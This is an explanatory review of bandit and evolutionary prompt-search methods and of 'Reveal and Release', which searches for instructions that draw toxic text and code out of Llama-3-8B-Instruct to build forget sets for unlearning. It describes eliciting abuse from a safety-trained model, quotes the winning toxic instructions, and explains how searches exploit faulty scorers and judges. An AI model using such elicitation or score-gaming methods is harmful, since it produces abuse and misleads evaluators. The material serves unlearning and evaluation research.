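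Soft prompts that led to the same instruction had markedly closer hidden representations than those that led to different ones, presumably because Vicuna was about to write the same thing. The small network has similar gradients for prompts with close representations, so testing one lowers the uncertainty about the others, and the search tends to move elsewhere.

Hidden representations also sped up learning, which is useful when the budget is small. In the tasks that Lin and colleagues plotted, they helped most in the early rounds, and a version that used the raw soft prompts became competitive once it had enough data.

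### Budget and results

INSTINCT starts with 40 random soft prompts to give the small network initial training data, then chooses another 125. If each of these 165 trials uses 20 validation examples, as in InstructZero, the search makes 3,300 calls to the closed model, not counting those used for tuning. For each task, Lin and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three values of $d'$ and three soft prompt lengths in the first of three runs, then reused the best combination in the other two.

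"Use Your INSTINCT" compares INSTINCT with four other methods on 30 small language tasks, such as finding antonyms or sorting words. Its main table covers the 20 harder tasks, on which at least one method scored below 0.8. INSTINCT was best on 11 of them, including four ties. Its average rank in the table is 2.1, compared with 2.25 for EvoPrompt and 3.2 for InstructZero. The paper's text gives INSTINCT's average rank as 1.8, which matches the table only if PromptBreeder, one of the four other methods, is left out.

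EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder are evolutionary methods, in which a language model rewrites and combines earlier prompts. The difference between 2.1 and 2.25 is small, and each result averages only three runs. The improvement over InstructZero is more convincing.

A bandit search can find a good instruction only if there is one among its candidates. When the task was to give the second letter of a word, INSTINCT scored 0.10, while APE, a simpler method in which ChatGPT proposes instructions, scored 0.75. Lin and colleagues then had ChatGPT rephrase every instruction before testing it, and INSTINCT's score rose to 0.97. Vicuna, which wrote the original instructions, had apparently had trouble putting the task into words, so choosing better among them would not have helped.

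### The regret guarantee and its limits

Bandit algorithms often come with a mathematical guarantee about regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_{t,a_t^*} - r_{t,a_t}\big)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the best one available. Trying a prompt that scores 0.5 when another would have scored 0.8 adds 0.3 to the regret.

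Zhou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, NeuralUCB's regret is at most of order

$$\tilde{d}\,\sqrt{T}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The effective dimension $\tilde{d}$ measures, roughly, how many independent patterns the network can pick out in the feature vectors. If it stays about the same as $T$ grows, four times as many rounds only double the bound, so the average loss per round halves.

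INSTINCT does not meet the theorem's assumptions. One step of the proof requires layers whose width grows with $(TK)^4$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $K$ is the number of candidates per round. For 125 rounds with 1,000 candidates each, this is more than $10^{20}$ units, before counting other factors, and INSTINCT has 100. The theorem also uses the full matrix $V$ and a weight that changes from round to round, whereas INSTINCT keeps only the diagonal and fixes the weight at 1. Finally, the theorem requires the feature vectors to be distinct across all rounds, but a fixed list of candidates repeats them. Counting each candidate once would probably solve this last problem.

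Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be empty. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, proved that for some reward functions the bound grows at least linearly with the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, it is at least

$$T\sqrt{K/2}$$

where $K$ is the number of arms per round. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed $T$ anyway, so with two or more arms this bound rules nothing out. The problem arises when the rewards depend substantially on every pattern in the features, including the ones the network finds hardest to learn. The effective dimension and another term in the bound can then become very large.

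This proof is about the bound and does not show that NeuralUCB's actual regret is linear. Deb and colleagues also measured regret on six classification datasets, feeding in more examples from whichever class an algorithm was getting wrong. NeuralUCB and three other existing algorithms performed erratically, and one of the team's own algorithms did better on all six datasets. But these tests used deliberately difficult inputs, unlike a search over a fixed list of prompts. The evidence for using NeuralUCB to search for prompts therefore comes mostly from experiments, such as those of Lin and colleagues, rather than from theory.

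### Low regret, the best prompt and a varied set

Low regret is also the wrong goal for most prompt searches. Regret counts the quality of every trial, which makes sense for a website that loses money whenever it shows a bad advertisement. Someone looking for a prompt cares only about the quality of the final prompt. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to NeuralUCB and to INSTINCT in particular.

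Suppose only one trial is left for candidates A and B from the earlier example. To maximise the total reward, the search should choose A, with its predicted 0.62. To find the best prompt, it should choose B, because B might turn out to be better, while another test of A would almost certainly leave A in the lead. NeuralUCB also chooses B because of its uncertainty bonus, but over a long search it is designed to spend more and more of its trials on prompts that already look good.

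Shi and colleagues suggest methods for identifying the best arm within a fixed budget. One is sequential halving, which tests all the remaining prompts equally in each phase and then drops the worse half. Eight prompts and a budget of 240 queries would give three phases of 80 queries. The eight prompts would get 10 queries each, the best four 20 each and the last two 40 each, so most of the queries would go toward comparing the strongest prompts.

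The plain version of sequential halving would not work for INSTINCT's list, since 165 trials are too few to test each of 10,000 candidates. For long lists, Shi and colleagues group similar prompts or predict scores from their embeddings, and report average gains of 16% to 45% over comparable methods when there were more prompts than queries. They also count each query as a separate trial, while each INSTINCT trial is already an average over a validation set, which makes repeating it less useful. Their objection is right about the goal, but it is less clear how much INSTINCT loses in practice.

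The objection also applies to unlearning. Xie and colleagues keep only the output of the best prompt from each search, so the quality of the other trials does not matter.

They also need a varied set of prompts, which neither goal provides. An algorithm that always finds the best prompt will return the same one every time, and that prompt may bring out only part of what the model knows. For example, if a model can be rude about many groups of people, the highest-scoring instruction may produce insults about just one. The uncertainty bonus makes the search try unfamiliar prompts to learn their scores, but different prompts can still produce similar text. To get variety, the score itself has to reward it, or the search needs a rule for keeping several prompts.

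### Prompt optimisers since INSTINCT

Bandits are now one of several established ways to search for prompts. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) lists them alongside beam search, which keeps a few promising prompts and expands them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) includes neural bandits with soft prompts, best-arm methods, and versions that let several organisations search jointly without sharing their data.

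Bandits can also choose how to change a prompt. Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers*, added a bandit to EvoPrompt. The bandit's arms were 11 pieces of advice for writing prompts, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving the model an expert role, plus the option of changing nothing. They used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws a value from each and picks the arm with the highest value. An arm succeeded if the new prompt scored higher than the prompts it came from.

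EvoPrompt alone averaged 48.4% accuracy on 27 reasoning tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding randomly chosen advice raised the average to 53.9%, and choosing the advice with Thompson sampling raised it to 55.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the advice itself, and the bandit added 1.8 points. When a language model chose the advice, accuracy was 52.9%, slightly worse than with random choice. Ashizawa and colleagues did not try a contextual bandit, which might have done better by taking the current prompt into account.

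*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) departs further from INSTINCT by using more than a numerical score. It runs a prompt on a few examples and gives a language model a record of each run, including any written feedback, such as a program's error message. The model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA keeps it and tests it on more examples.

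GEPA also keeps a varied set of prompts, retaining each one that has the best score on at least one example unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then randomly picks one to revise, favouring those with the best score on more examples. In a test on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt. Always revising the best prompt improved it by 6.1 points and tended to get stuck on an early success.

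Across six tasks with the same model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, reached 47.8, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9. GEPA used an average of about 3,900 runs per task, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. GEPA's number of runs is similar to the 3,300 calls estimated for INSTINCT, but the tasks and models differ, and Agrawal and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

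For most prompt optimisation, an approach like GEPA now looks more promising than a search over soft prompts. Current language models are much better than Vicuna at writing instructions, and written feedback gives them far more information than a score does. Keeping prompts that succeed on different examples would also be useful for bringing out different parts of what a model knows.

It is less clear which approach is better for collecting forget data. GEPA needs a language model to write the instructions, and many models might refuse to write ones that elicit abuse or dangerous knowledge. A soft prompt fed directly to the target model avoids this problem and can also represent inputs that no sentence would produce. But a person can read GEPA's prompts and see why they work, which is difficult with a soft prompt because it is a list of numbers.

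Both approaches can also find prompts that score well for the wrong reason. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, asking for prompts that made a model fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed irrelevant trivia into the instructions and reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses, however, ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" copied from the instructions instead of an actual answer. The low score came largely from confusion about the answer format, so it was a poor measure of the model's ability to do mathematics.

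## How the search scores relevance and diversity

The bandit algorithm receives a single number for each prompt, so the search can target only what that number measures. Xie and colleagues calculate it from two scores. The relevance score $\tau$ measures how strongly the outputs show the target, and the Vendi score $v$ measures how much the outputs differ from one another.

### Relevance for toxic text and code

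For toxic text, relevance is the score from the Perspective API, a free service that rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Its developer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. For code, relevance is pass@1, the share of programming tasks for which the model's first attempt passes the tests.

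The tests are more trustworthy than the toxicity score. A wrong program sometimes passes when there are few tests, but code that merely looks right usually fails. The toxicity score is only a classifier's estimate based on the wording. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API and collects its known errors. The API misses implicit hate, which a reader needs background knowledge to recognise, and it flags too much African-American English and too many reclaimed slurs. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. The API also scores only the first 501 characters, so later abuse doesn't affect the score.

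A search guided by this score will probably favour open swearing in English. A prompt that brought out polite contempt would rank low, even if the model could write a lot of it.

Jigsaw has also retrained the scorer without announcing every update. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody can repeat the toxicity search with the original scorer. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but a search needs scores for text the model has just written. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition of toxicity. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written policy as input, so the developer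 has to define toxicity.

### Is it a mild assumption?

Xie and colleagues assume that some measure of relevance is available, which they call "a mild assumption" because evaluating unlearning requires one anyway, even with external data. Evaluation does require such a measure, but a search needs one with additional properties.

First, the score has to work on open-ended text. Many evaluations use fixed questions with known answers. The multiple-choice questions in WMDP, for example, can show that a model has lost knowledge of biosecurity, but they cannot be used to rate a paragraph the model has just written about a virus. A developer could therefore have a good evaluation but still lack a score to guide the search.

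The developer also needs a separate measure for the final evaluation. If the same scorer guides the search and grades the unlearned model, and it misses veiled insults, the search will not collect them, unlearning will not target them, and the evaluation will not count the ones that remain. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity in toxicity research, where Perspective supplied the labels for training new systems and then graded those systems. Xie and colleagues also grade their unlearned model with Perspective, so their toxicity results are better evidence about open abuse than about veiled abuse.

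### Facts that only sound right

The assumption is much stronger for hazardous knowledge, because a scorer has to distinguish working instructions from instructions that sound confident but don't work, and the two can look alike.

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 20 harmfulness scorers on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and responses. They count a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person asking. They graded each scorer on how reliably it ranked harmful responses above harmless ones, and the best existing scorer reached 0.823 out of 1. Language models acting as judges tended to overrate empty affirmations, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing useful, even when instructed to treat such responses as harmless.

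Two older measures, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than the language-model judges. Both compare a response's wording with that of a reference answer, here a harmful one, but a developer who already had plenty of these answers would have little need to search for more. Yang and colleagues then used the two measures to prepare 300 examples for fine-tuning a judge, and the fine-tuned judge outperformed all the existing scorers. This may be a workable compromise because 300 examples are far fewer than most forget sets contain, although someone still has to obtain them.

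A judge also has to know the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and more reliable with overt harm such as violence. Different judges often disagreed about the same output. Instructions in biology or chemistry are probably more like financial advice, because their danger depends on technical details rather than violent language.

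Private facts raise a simpler version of the same problem. A model asked for a stranger's address may invent one with a plausible street and postcode, and a scorer that only checks whether the output contains an address would give it the maximum score.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) offers a stricter test. It compares the probability a model gives to a true fact about a person, such as their place of birth, with the probabilities it gives to false alternatives, using several wordings of the prompt. If the true value ranks high, the model probably holds the fact. Staufer applied the test to 200 people and 15 models and found that models memorised more about people with a larger presence on the web.

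This test works for details that a person can list, because that person knows the true values. It cannot score details that nobody thought to list, which are what the search is supposed to find. It could also miss a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, because it checks for the true value.

Such a falsehood still belongs in the forget set, but something the model made up once is more like the never-learned facts in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Adding those facts to the forget set also lowered the average probability of correct answers to questions about real authors, which ended at 0.004 instead of 0.063, although the written answers were only slightly worse. A relevance score based on a single output cannot distinguish a consistent falsehood from one the model made up once, so the developer would need several samples.

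However, samples can agree on a false answer. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) finds invented passages by comparing a model's text with both trusted evidence and other samples. It aims to remove false memories, and it acknowledges that choosing accurate content for removal requires another signal, such as a policy or a record of the content's source. For hazardous knowledge, the trusted evidence might itself be material the developer should not have.

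### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted their measure of diversity from ecology, where researchers ask how many equally common species would be as diverse as a given population. For a set of $n$ outputs, the calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Xie and colleagues use a model called all-roberta-large-v1.
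2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of outputs and put the results in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. Each output has similarity 1 with itself.
3. Divide the matrix by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. None of them is negative, and they add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$v = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

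If the outputs fall into groups of identical texts and the groups have nothing in common, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the outputs. Ten groups of equal size give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and a score of 10, however many outputs each group contains.

Two outputs with similarity $s$ show what happens in between. The normalised matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$\frac{K}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{1+s}{2}, \quad \lambda_2 = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

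If the two outputs are identical, their similarity is $s = 1$, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. At $s = 0.8$, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325, and the score is about 1.38, so two similar outputs count as somewhat more than one. At $s = 0$, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2.

A new batch of outputs can be varied and still repeat what the developer already has. Suppose the developer has collected 100 outputs with a Vendi score of 10, and a new prompt produces another 100 that also score 10. If the new outputs cover the same ten subjects in the same proportions, the 200 outputs together still score 10. If the two batches have nothing in common, a formula from Friedman and Dieng gives the combined score:

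$$v = e^{H(0.5,\,0.5)} \times 10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 2 \times 10 = 20$$

where $H(0.5, 0.5) = \log 2$ is the entropy of the two batches' shares. Scored alone, the new batch gets 10 in both cases. The search by Xie and colleagues therefore calculates $v$ for the new outputs together with everything collected in earlier rounds.

### What embedding-based diversity misses

The Vendi score depends on the embeddings, and texts that differ in an important way can have similar embeddings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues compared 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). They built series of five 10,000-item datasets in which only one property increased: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across topics, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order.

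On simulated embeddings, the Vendi score was close to perfect for all three properties. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average correlation with the correct order fell to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Graph Entropy did best, at 0.88. Average pairwise distance, a popular measure, did worse than both. The Vendi score is a reasonable choice, but no measure responded to only one of the three properties. A higher score may therefore mean that a prompt brought out new subjects, or only that it spread the outputs more evenly over the old ones.

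Results also varied with the embedding model. When Su and colleagues used embeddings designed to represent writing style, the measures could not capture differences in meaning. Embeddings designed for meaning probably miss some differences too. Two home addresses that differ only in the house number are separate private facts, but their embeddings are likely to be almost the same, so finding the second would hardly raise the score.

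Rare outputs also have little effect on the standard Vendi score. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, give an example with four classes, one of them rare, in which the score is only about 3. They generalise it with a setting $q$:

$$v_q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\,\log \sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)$$

The standard score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1, and smaller values of $q$ give rare items more weight. For example, suppose 90% of a model's insults concern one group of people, 5% concern each of two others, and the three kinds of insult have nothing in common. The standard score is 1.48, while the score at $q = 0.1$ is 2.73, much closer to the true count of three.

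A forget set should cover rare material too, so a low $q$ seems better for unlearning. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. But a low $q$ also makes the score more sensitive to small variations within a class, such as rewordings of the same insult.

### Combining the two scores

Xie and colleagues combine relevance and diversity with a weighted harmonic mean:

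$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on diversity. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs. This is useful when both inputs have the same scale, because a very high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on the other. But here relevance is at most 1 and the Vendi score is at least 1, so relevance is never the larger of the two and usually decides the result.

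The table illustrates this with made-up values for a set of 100 outputs and $\alpha = 0.5$. Its last two columns show alternatives to the published formula.

| Vendi score $v$ | Relevance $\tau$ | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean with $v$ divided by 100 | Product $\tau v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.48 | 24 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 48 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 28 |

Under the published formula, doubling the diversity raises the score by less than 0.01, while raising relevance from 0.6 to 0.7 adds almost 0.2. However diverse the outputs are, the score cannot exceed $\tau/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.2 for a relevance of 0.6. Identical outputs with the same relevance would score 0.75, so extreme repetition does lower the score, but further variety makes little difference once $v$ passes about 10.

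The earlier example of two batches shows how this could affect a search. The entirely new batch would score 1.165 with a relevance of 0.60. The batch that only repeated old subjects would score higher, at 1.168, if its relevance were 0.62.

A different weight could correct the imbalance. At $v = 40$ and $\tau = 0.6$, a 1% rise in either measure has the same effect if $\alpha$ is about 0.985. Xie and colleagues' algorithm takes $\alpha$ as an input, but the paper gives neither its value nor any rescaling of $v$, and the publication record links to no code that would show either. If they used the formula as printed with a weight near 0.5, the search optimized almost entirely for relevance.

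Dividing $v$ by the number of outputs would put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. The doubled diversity in the table would then matter more than the rise in relevance. The number of outputs grows during the search, but this need not distort comparisons within a round if every prompt produces the same number.

The search can also multiply the two measures. In *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Dieng (2024) multiply the Vendi score by the items' average quality and interpret the product as the effective number of high-quality items. Rescaling either measure multiplies every prompt's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) uses the same product and notes that the average quality must not be negative. Toxicity scores and pass@1 meet this condition, but a log-probability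 would not. The product can also reach the tens, so a NeuralUCB search might need a different weight on its uncertainty bonus.

### How a search exploits a faulty scorer

The product of average toxicity and Vendi score can rise when harmless outputs are added. For example, 100 outputs with an average toxicity of 0.6 and a Vendi score of 40 have a product of 24. Adding ten harmless outputs that have nothing in common with the others or with each other lowers the average toxicity to 0.55, but raises the Vendi score to about 47.8 and the product to 26.1. A search could therefore select a prompt that sometimes makes the model produce harmless, off-topic text, which would end up in the forget set.

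Nguyen and Dieng avoid this elsewhere by measuring diversity only among items that meet the goal. This method would suit code, where a search could calculate the Vendi score over the programs that pass their tests. Toxicity has no such natural boundary, so the developer would have to choose a threshold.

Faults in the relevance score are harder to avoid, because searching makes them more important. A scorer can be accurate enough for evaluation but unsafe to search with. Suppose one prompt in 50 leads to worthless text that the scorer rates at 0.95, while every other prompt gets an accurate score between 0.5 and 0.8. The average score of randomly chosen prompts would be off by less than 0.02. But a search that tried 165 random prompts would include about three of the misleading ones and choose one of them as the best.

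The empty affirmations that judges overrate are a likely example. A search for hazardous knowledge might settle on a prompt that makes the model agree to help but give no usable instructions. Unlearning on those outputs could make the model less willing to agree to requests while leaving the hazardous knowledge in place. If the same judge then graded the unlearned model, the unlearning could appear to have worked.

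A developer can check whether the search has found a fault in its scorer by having people read a sample of the collected outputs, or by rating the sample with a second scorer that the search did not use. If the first scorer's ratings rise during the search and the second's do not, it probably has. The second scorer needs different weaknesses from the first, so Detoxify would be a poor check on Perspective.

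## How Reveal and Release collects forget data

Reveal and Release runs the bandit search in two nested loops. The inner loop searches for one good instruction, and the outer loop uses it to collect text before starting the search again. Xie and colleagues ran three outer rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

### The two loops

The procedure, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, begins with an empty collection, a set of soft prompts and a list of inputs, such as unfinished sentences. Each outer round has six steps:

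1. Start a new small network with ten high-scoring soft prompts from earlier rounds.
2. Pick the soft prompt with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty bonus.
3. Run the target model on the inputs with this prompt.
4. Measure the relevance of the responses and the Vendi score of the responses together with the collection, and combine the two.
5. Update the network with the result, and go back to step 2 until the round's trials run out.
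6. Take the best prompt, run the target model on the inputs and add the responses to the collection.

The first round has no earlier prompts to start from, so Xie and colleagues may have begun with 40 random ones, as INSTINCT, the search method they build on, does. Later rounds inherit ten prompts, with scores computed when the collection was smaller. The Vendi score usually rises as the collection grows, so these scores are not quite comparable with new ones, and the paper doesn't mention recomputing them.

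The paper also omits the number of trials per round and the number of soft prompts, so we don't know how much computation the search needs. As written, Algorithm 1 runs every trial on all the inputs. With about 89,500 inputs and the 125 trials that INSTINCT uses, three rounds would require about 34 million responses, so the team probably tested each prompt on a sample.

The Vendi score looks expensive too, since a similarity matrix for 89,500 responses has 8 billion entries. But there is a shortcut if the similarity of two texts is the inner product of their embeddings. Let $X$ be the matrix with one embedding per row, for $n$ responses. Then

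$$\frac{1}{n}XX^\top \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$$

have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The embedding model here produces 1,024 numbers per text, so the second matrix is only 1,024 by 1,024. This also means that the score can never exceed 1,024, however many responses the developer collects.

### One round with invented numbers

Suppose the target is toxicity, the inputs are 100 unfinished sentences, and diversity and relevance have equal weight. The 100 responses kept from the first round have a Vendi score of 20. The table shows four trials from the second round. The instructions and numbers are invented.

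| Trial | Instruction | Predicted score | Uncertainty bonus | Relevance | Vendi score with collection | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply angrily | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Mock the writer | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 27 | **1.19** |
| 3 | Summarise the text | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 34 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Insult the reader | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 22 | 1.13 |

The search tries the angry reply first because its total of 1.25 is the highest. The model completes the 100 sentences, and the toxicity scorer gives the completions an average of 0.45. Together with the 100 responses from the first round, the completions have a Vendi score of 30. The combined score is 0.89, a little below the prediction, so the network lowers its estimate for similar prompts. The third trial tests a prompt with an uncertain predicted score, which produces varied but harmless text and scores badly.

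The instruction to mock the writer wins the round. The model responds to the 100 sentences again under that instruction, and the average toxicity is 0.59 instead of 0.61, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually slightly too high. Algorithm 1 adds all 100 responses to the collection, including the harmless ones, because it has no step that filters individual responses. The collection now has 200 responses and a Vendi score of about 27.

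In the third round, more mockery would leave the Vendi score near 27, while a new style of abuse might raise it to 33. But when relevance and diversity have equal weights, extra diversity adds little reward, so the search would pick mockery again if its relevance were 0.61 and the new style's were 0.60.

### The inputs

An instruction such as "reply angrily" has to be paired with an input to reply to. For toxicity, Xie and colleagues took inputs from RealToxicityPrompts and from CivilComments, a collection of reader comments from news websites. For code, they used the task descriptions in MBPP. They discarded the original answers and had the target model write its own.

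Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the first of these datasets, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They split each sentence in half, into a prompt and a continuation. The toxic part was usually in only one half, so a toxic prompt often has a harmless continuation. Many of the original continuations would make poor examples of toxic writing, which is a good reason to discard them.

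The inputs can elicit toxic text without any instruction. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-3 the inputs alone and sampled 25 continuations of each, at least one continuation was toxic for 87% of the toxic inputs and 50% of the others. It is much harder to get toxic text from newer chat models, but the choice of inputs probably still affects what a search collects.

Reveal and Release thus still needs task inputs, though it no longer needs forget answers. Inputs are easy to get for toxicity and code, where anyone can download thousands of suitable ones. They are harder to get for private facts or hazardous knowledge, because somebody would have to write questions about the person or the pathogen, and the collected data would tend to cover only what they thought to ask. The search varies only the instruction, so it does not fully solve the problem for someone who cannot tell what a model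 knows about them.

### How much data the search produced

After three rounds, Xie and colleagues had collected 89,497 toxicity samples and 1,009 different pieces of code. The code collection was 2.7 times as large as the set of 374 reference solutions that MBPP supplies for the same purpose.

The toxicity samples included 1,095 from "challenging" prompts. Gehman and colleagues identified 1,225 such prompts, which led all five language models they tested to write text with a toxicity of 0.9 or more. Most were either toxic themselves or innocent but contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Later researchers use a slightly smaller set; *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, tests detoxification on about 1,199 prompts.

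From these figures, the final collection appears to have one response per prompt. Xie and colleagues probably held back 104 challenging prompts for testing, because the toxicity rates they report for such prompts are all multiples of 1/104. Adding these 104 to the 1,095 gives exactly 1,199. The full 89,497 is also about 90% of the number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, so the collection probably includes few responses to CivilComments.

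Algorithm 1 would have produced three responses per prompt, one per round. The team may have divided the prompts among the rounds or kept only one response to each, but the paper does not explain this. The code figures fit the algorithm better. Three passes over 374 tasks give 1,122 programs, and removing 113 duplicates would leave 1,009.

A large yield therefore comes partly from having many inputs. A model given 89,497 different sentences to continue will write 89,497 responses whether the instruction is good or bad. The quality of the responses matters more, but the paper reports neither the average toxicity nor the Vendi score of the finished collection. Some responses could be refusals, because Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decline abusive requests. Subtracting a forget module trained on refusals would push the model towards refusing less.

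### The winning instructions

For toxicity, the best instruction in the first round was "The instruction was to generate a response that is toxic and insulting." The best instruction in the second round replaced "generate" with "provide". The best in the third was literally a request for an AI system that can generate such a response, rather than for the response itself.

The odd opening comes from the method, INSTINCT, which gives its instruction-writing model the words "The instruction was to" to complete. Chen and colleagues used the same opening in InstructZero. Its appearance here strongly suggests that Xie and colleagues also had a model turn each soft prompt into words, although Algorithm 1 describes soft prompts going straight into the target model. If so, their search could only reach inputs that can be written as sentences, and it needed a model that would write a request for abuse.

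Reveal and Release may also have needed a few forget answers. If Xie and colleagues kept the five solved examples that INSTINCT uses, they must have supplied some toxic responses and some finished programs. Five examples are easy to find for toxicity or code but could be hard to find for hazardous knowledge, though a developer could replace them with a description of the task.

The instructions for code are worse. The first is to write a function that takes an integer and returns a string, which is wrong for most of the tasks, and it breaks off after "I was given the following input and expected output". The second and third each include a specific problem, one about the longest distance to a point on a grid and the other about the maximum 24-hour time in a 12-hour format. The instruction-writing model had apparently started copying one of its examples. A target model given the second instruction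 with a task about sorting a list would have received two unrelated problems.

These instructions nevertheless had the highest scores in their rounds. The most likely explanation is that the instructions hardly mattered, because an MBPP task description already asks for a function and the model could follow the description and ignore the instruction. Confusing instructions may even have scored higher on diversity if they made the model write less predictable programs.

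Xie and colleagues admit that the quality of the instructions "is not always ideal". They blame this partly on the difficulty of their tasks, which call for varied and meaningful text, whereas earlier searches had simpler goals such as finding synonyms. The difficulty may contribute, but it doesn't explain why an instruction contained an example problem, which looks like a fault in the step that turns soft prompts into words. A rephrasing step like the one Lin and colleagues tested might have fixed it.

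Difficulty does not explain the similarity of the three toxicity instructions either. The third round was supposed to find text unlike what the first two had collected, but it ended with nearly the same request. One possible cause is the score, which hardly rewards diversity if the weight was near 0.5. The ten inherited prompts may also have drawn each new search back to where the last one succeeded. Or the instruction-writing model may have written similar instructions because it saw the same examples every time. The paper has no experiment that separates these causes. Because the instructions were so similar, most of the variety in the toxicity data must have come from the inputs and from random sampling.

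### Name recognition without a search

The third task in the paper is named entity recognition, in which a model lists the names of a certain kind that appear in a passage. Xie and colleagues wanted the model to lose the ability to identify people while still recognising organisations, concepts, locations and dates.

For named-entity recognition, Reveal and Release used a fixed, hand-written prompt instead of the bandit search. The model was told to identify any entities of the given type in a passage and to respond only with a list, or with an empty list if there were none. The paper's example passage is about a family fishery in the town of Leland and mentions Nels Carlson and Joe Campo. The passages came from UniversalNER, an existing dataset, and the model's own lists replaced the dataset's labels.

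Reveal and Release does not search for prompts in the name-recognition task, on the grounds that the diversity score does not apply there. This makes sense, because the passage determines the correct list, so a prompt that produced more varied lists would only be producing errors. A search using relevance alone could still have looked for the prompt that produced the most accurate lists. The name-recognition results are therefore evidence about internal data and the unlearning method, but not about searching for prompts.

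The model's lists contain its mistakes. Before unlearning, its F1 score for persons, which penalises both missed names and false ones, was only 0.54 out of 1. Lists with these mistakes would be bad labels for ordinary training, but the mistakes may be an advantage for unlearning because the lists record what the model does when someone asks it for names.

### Handling the collected text

A successful search leaves the developer with a large file of harmful text and a list of prompts that produce more of it. Xie and colleagues warn on the first page that their paper includes model outputs that may be offensive, but they do not describe how they stored the data or who read it.

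*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) offers guidelines for this situation. It distinguishes harmful text that researchers seek out from text they come across by accident. Text they seek out is more concentrated, but they can prepare for it. The guidelines recommend teamwork, regular check-ins, psychological support and using dummy data while building the software. Dummy data suits a prompt search well because a developer can test the whole procedure on a harmless target, such as compliments, before switching to abuse.

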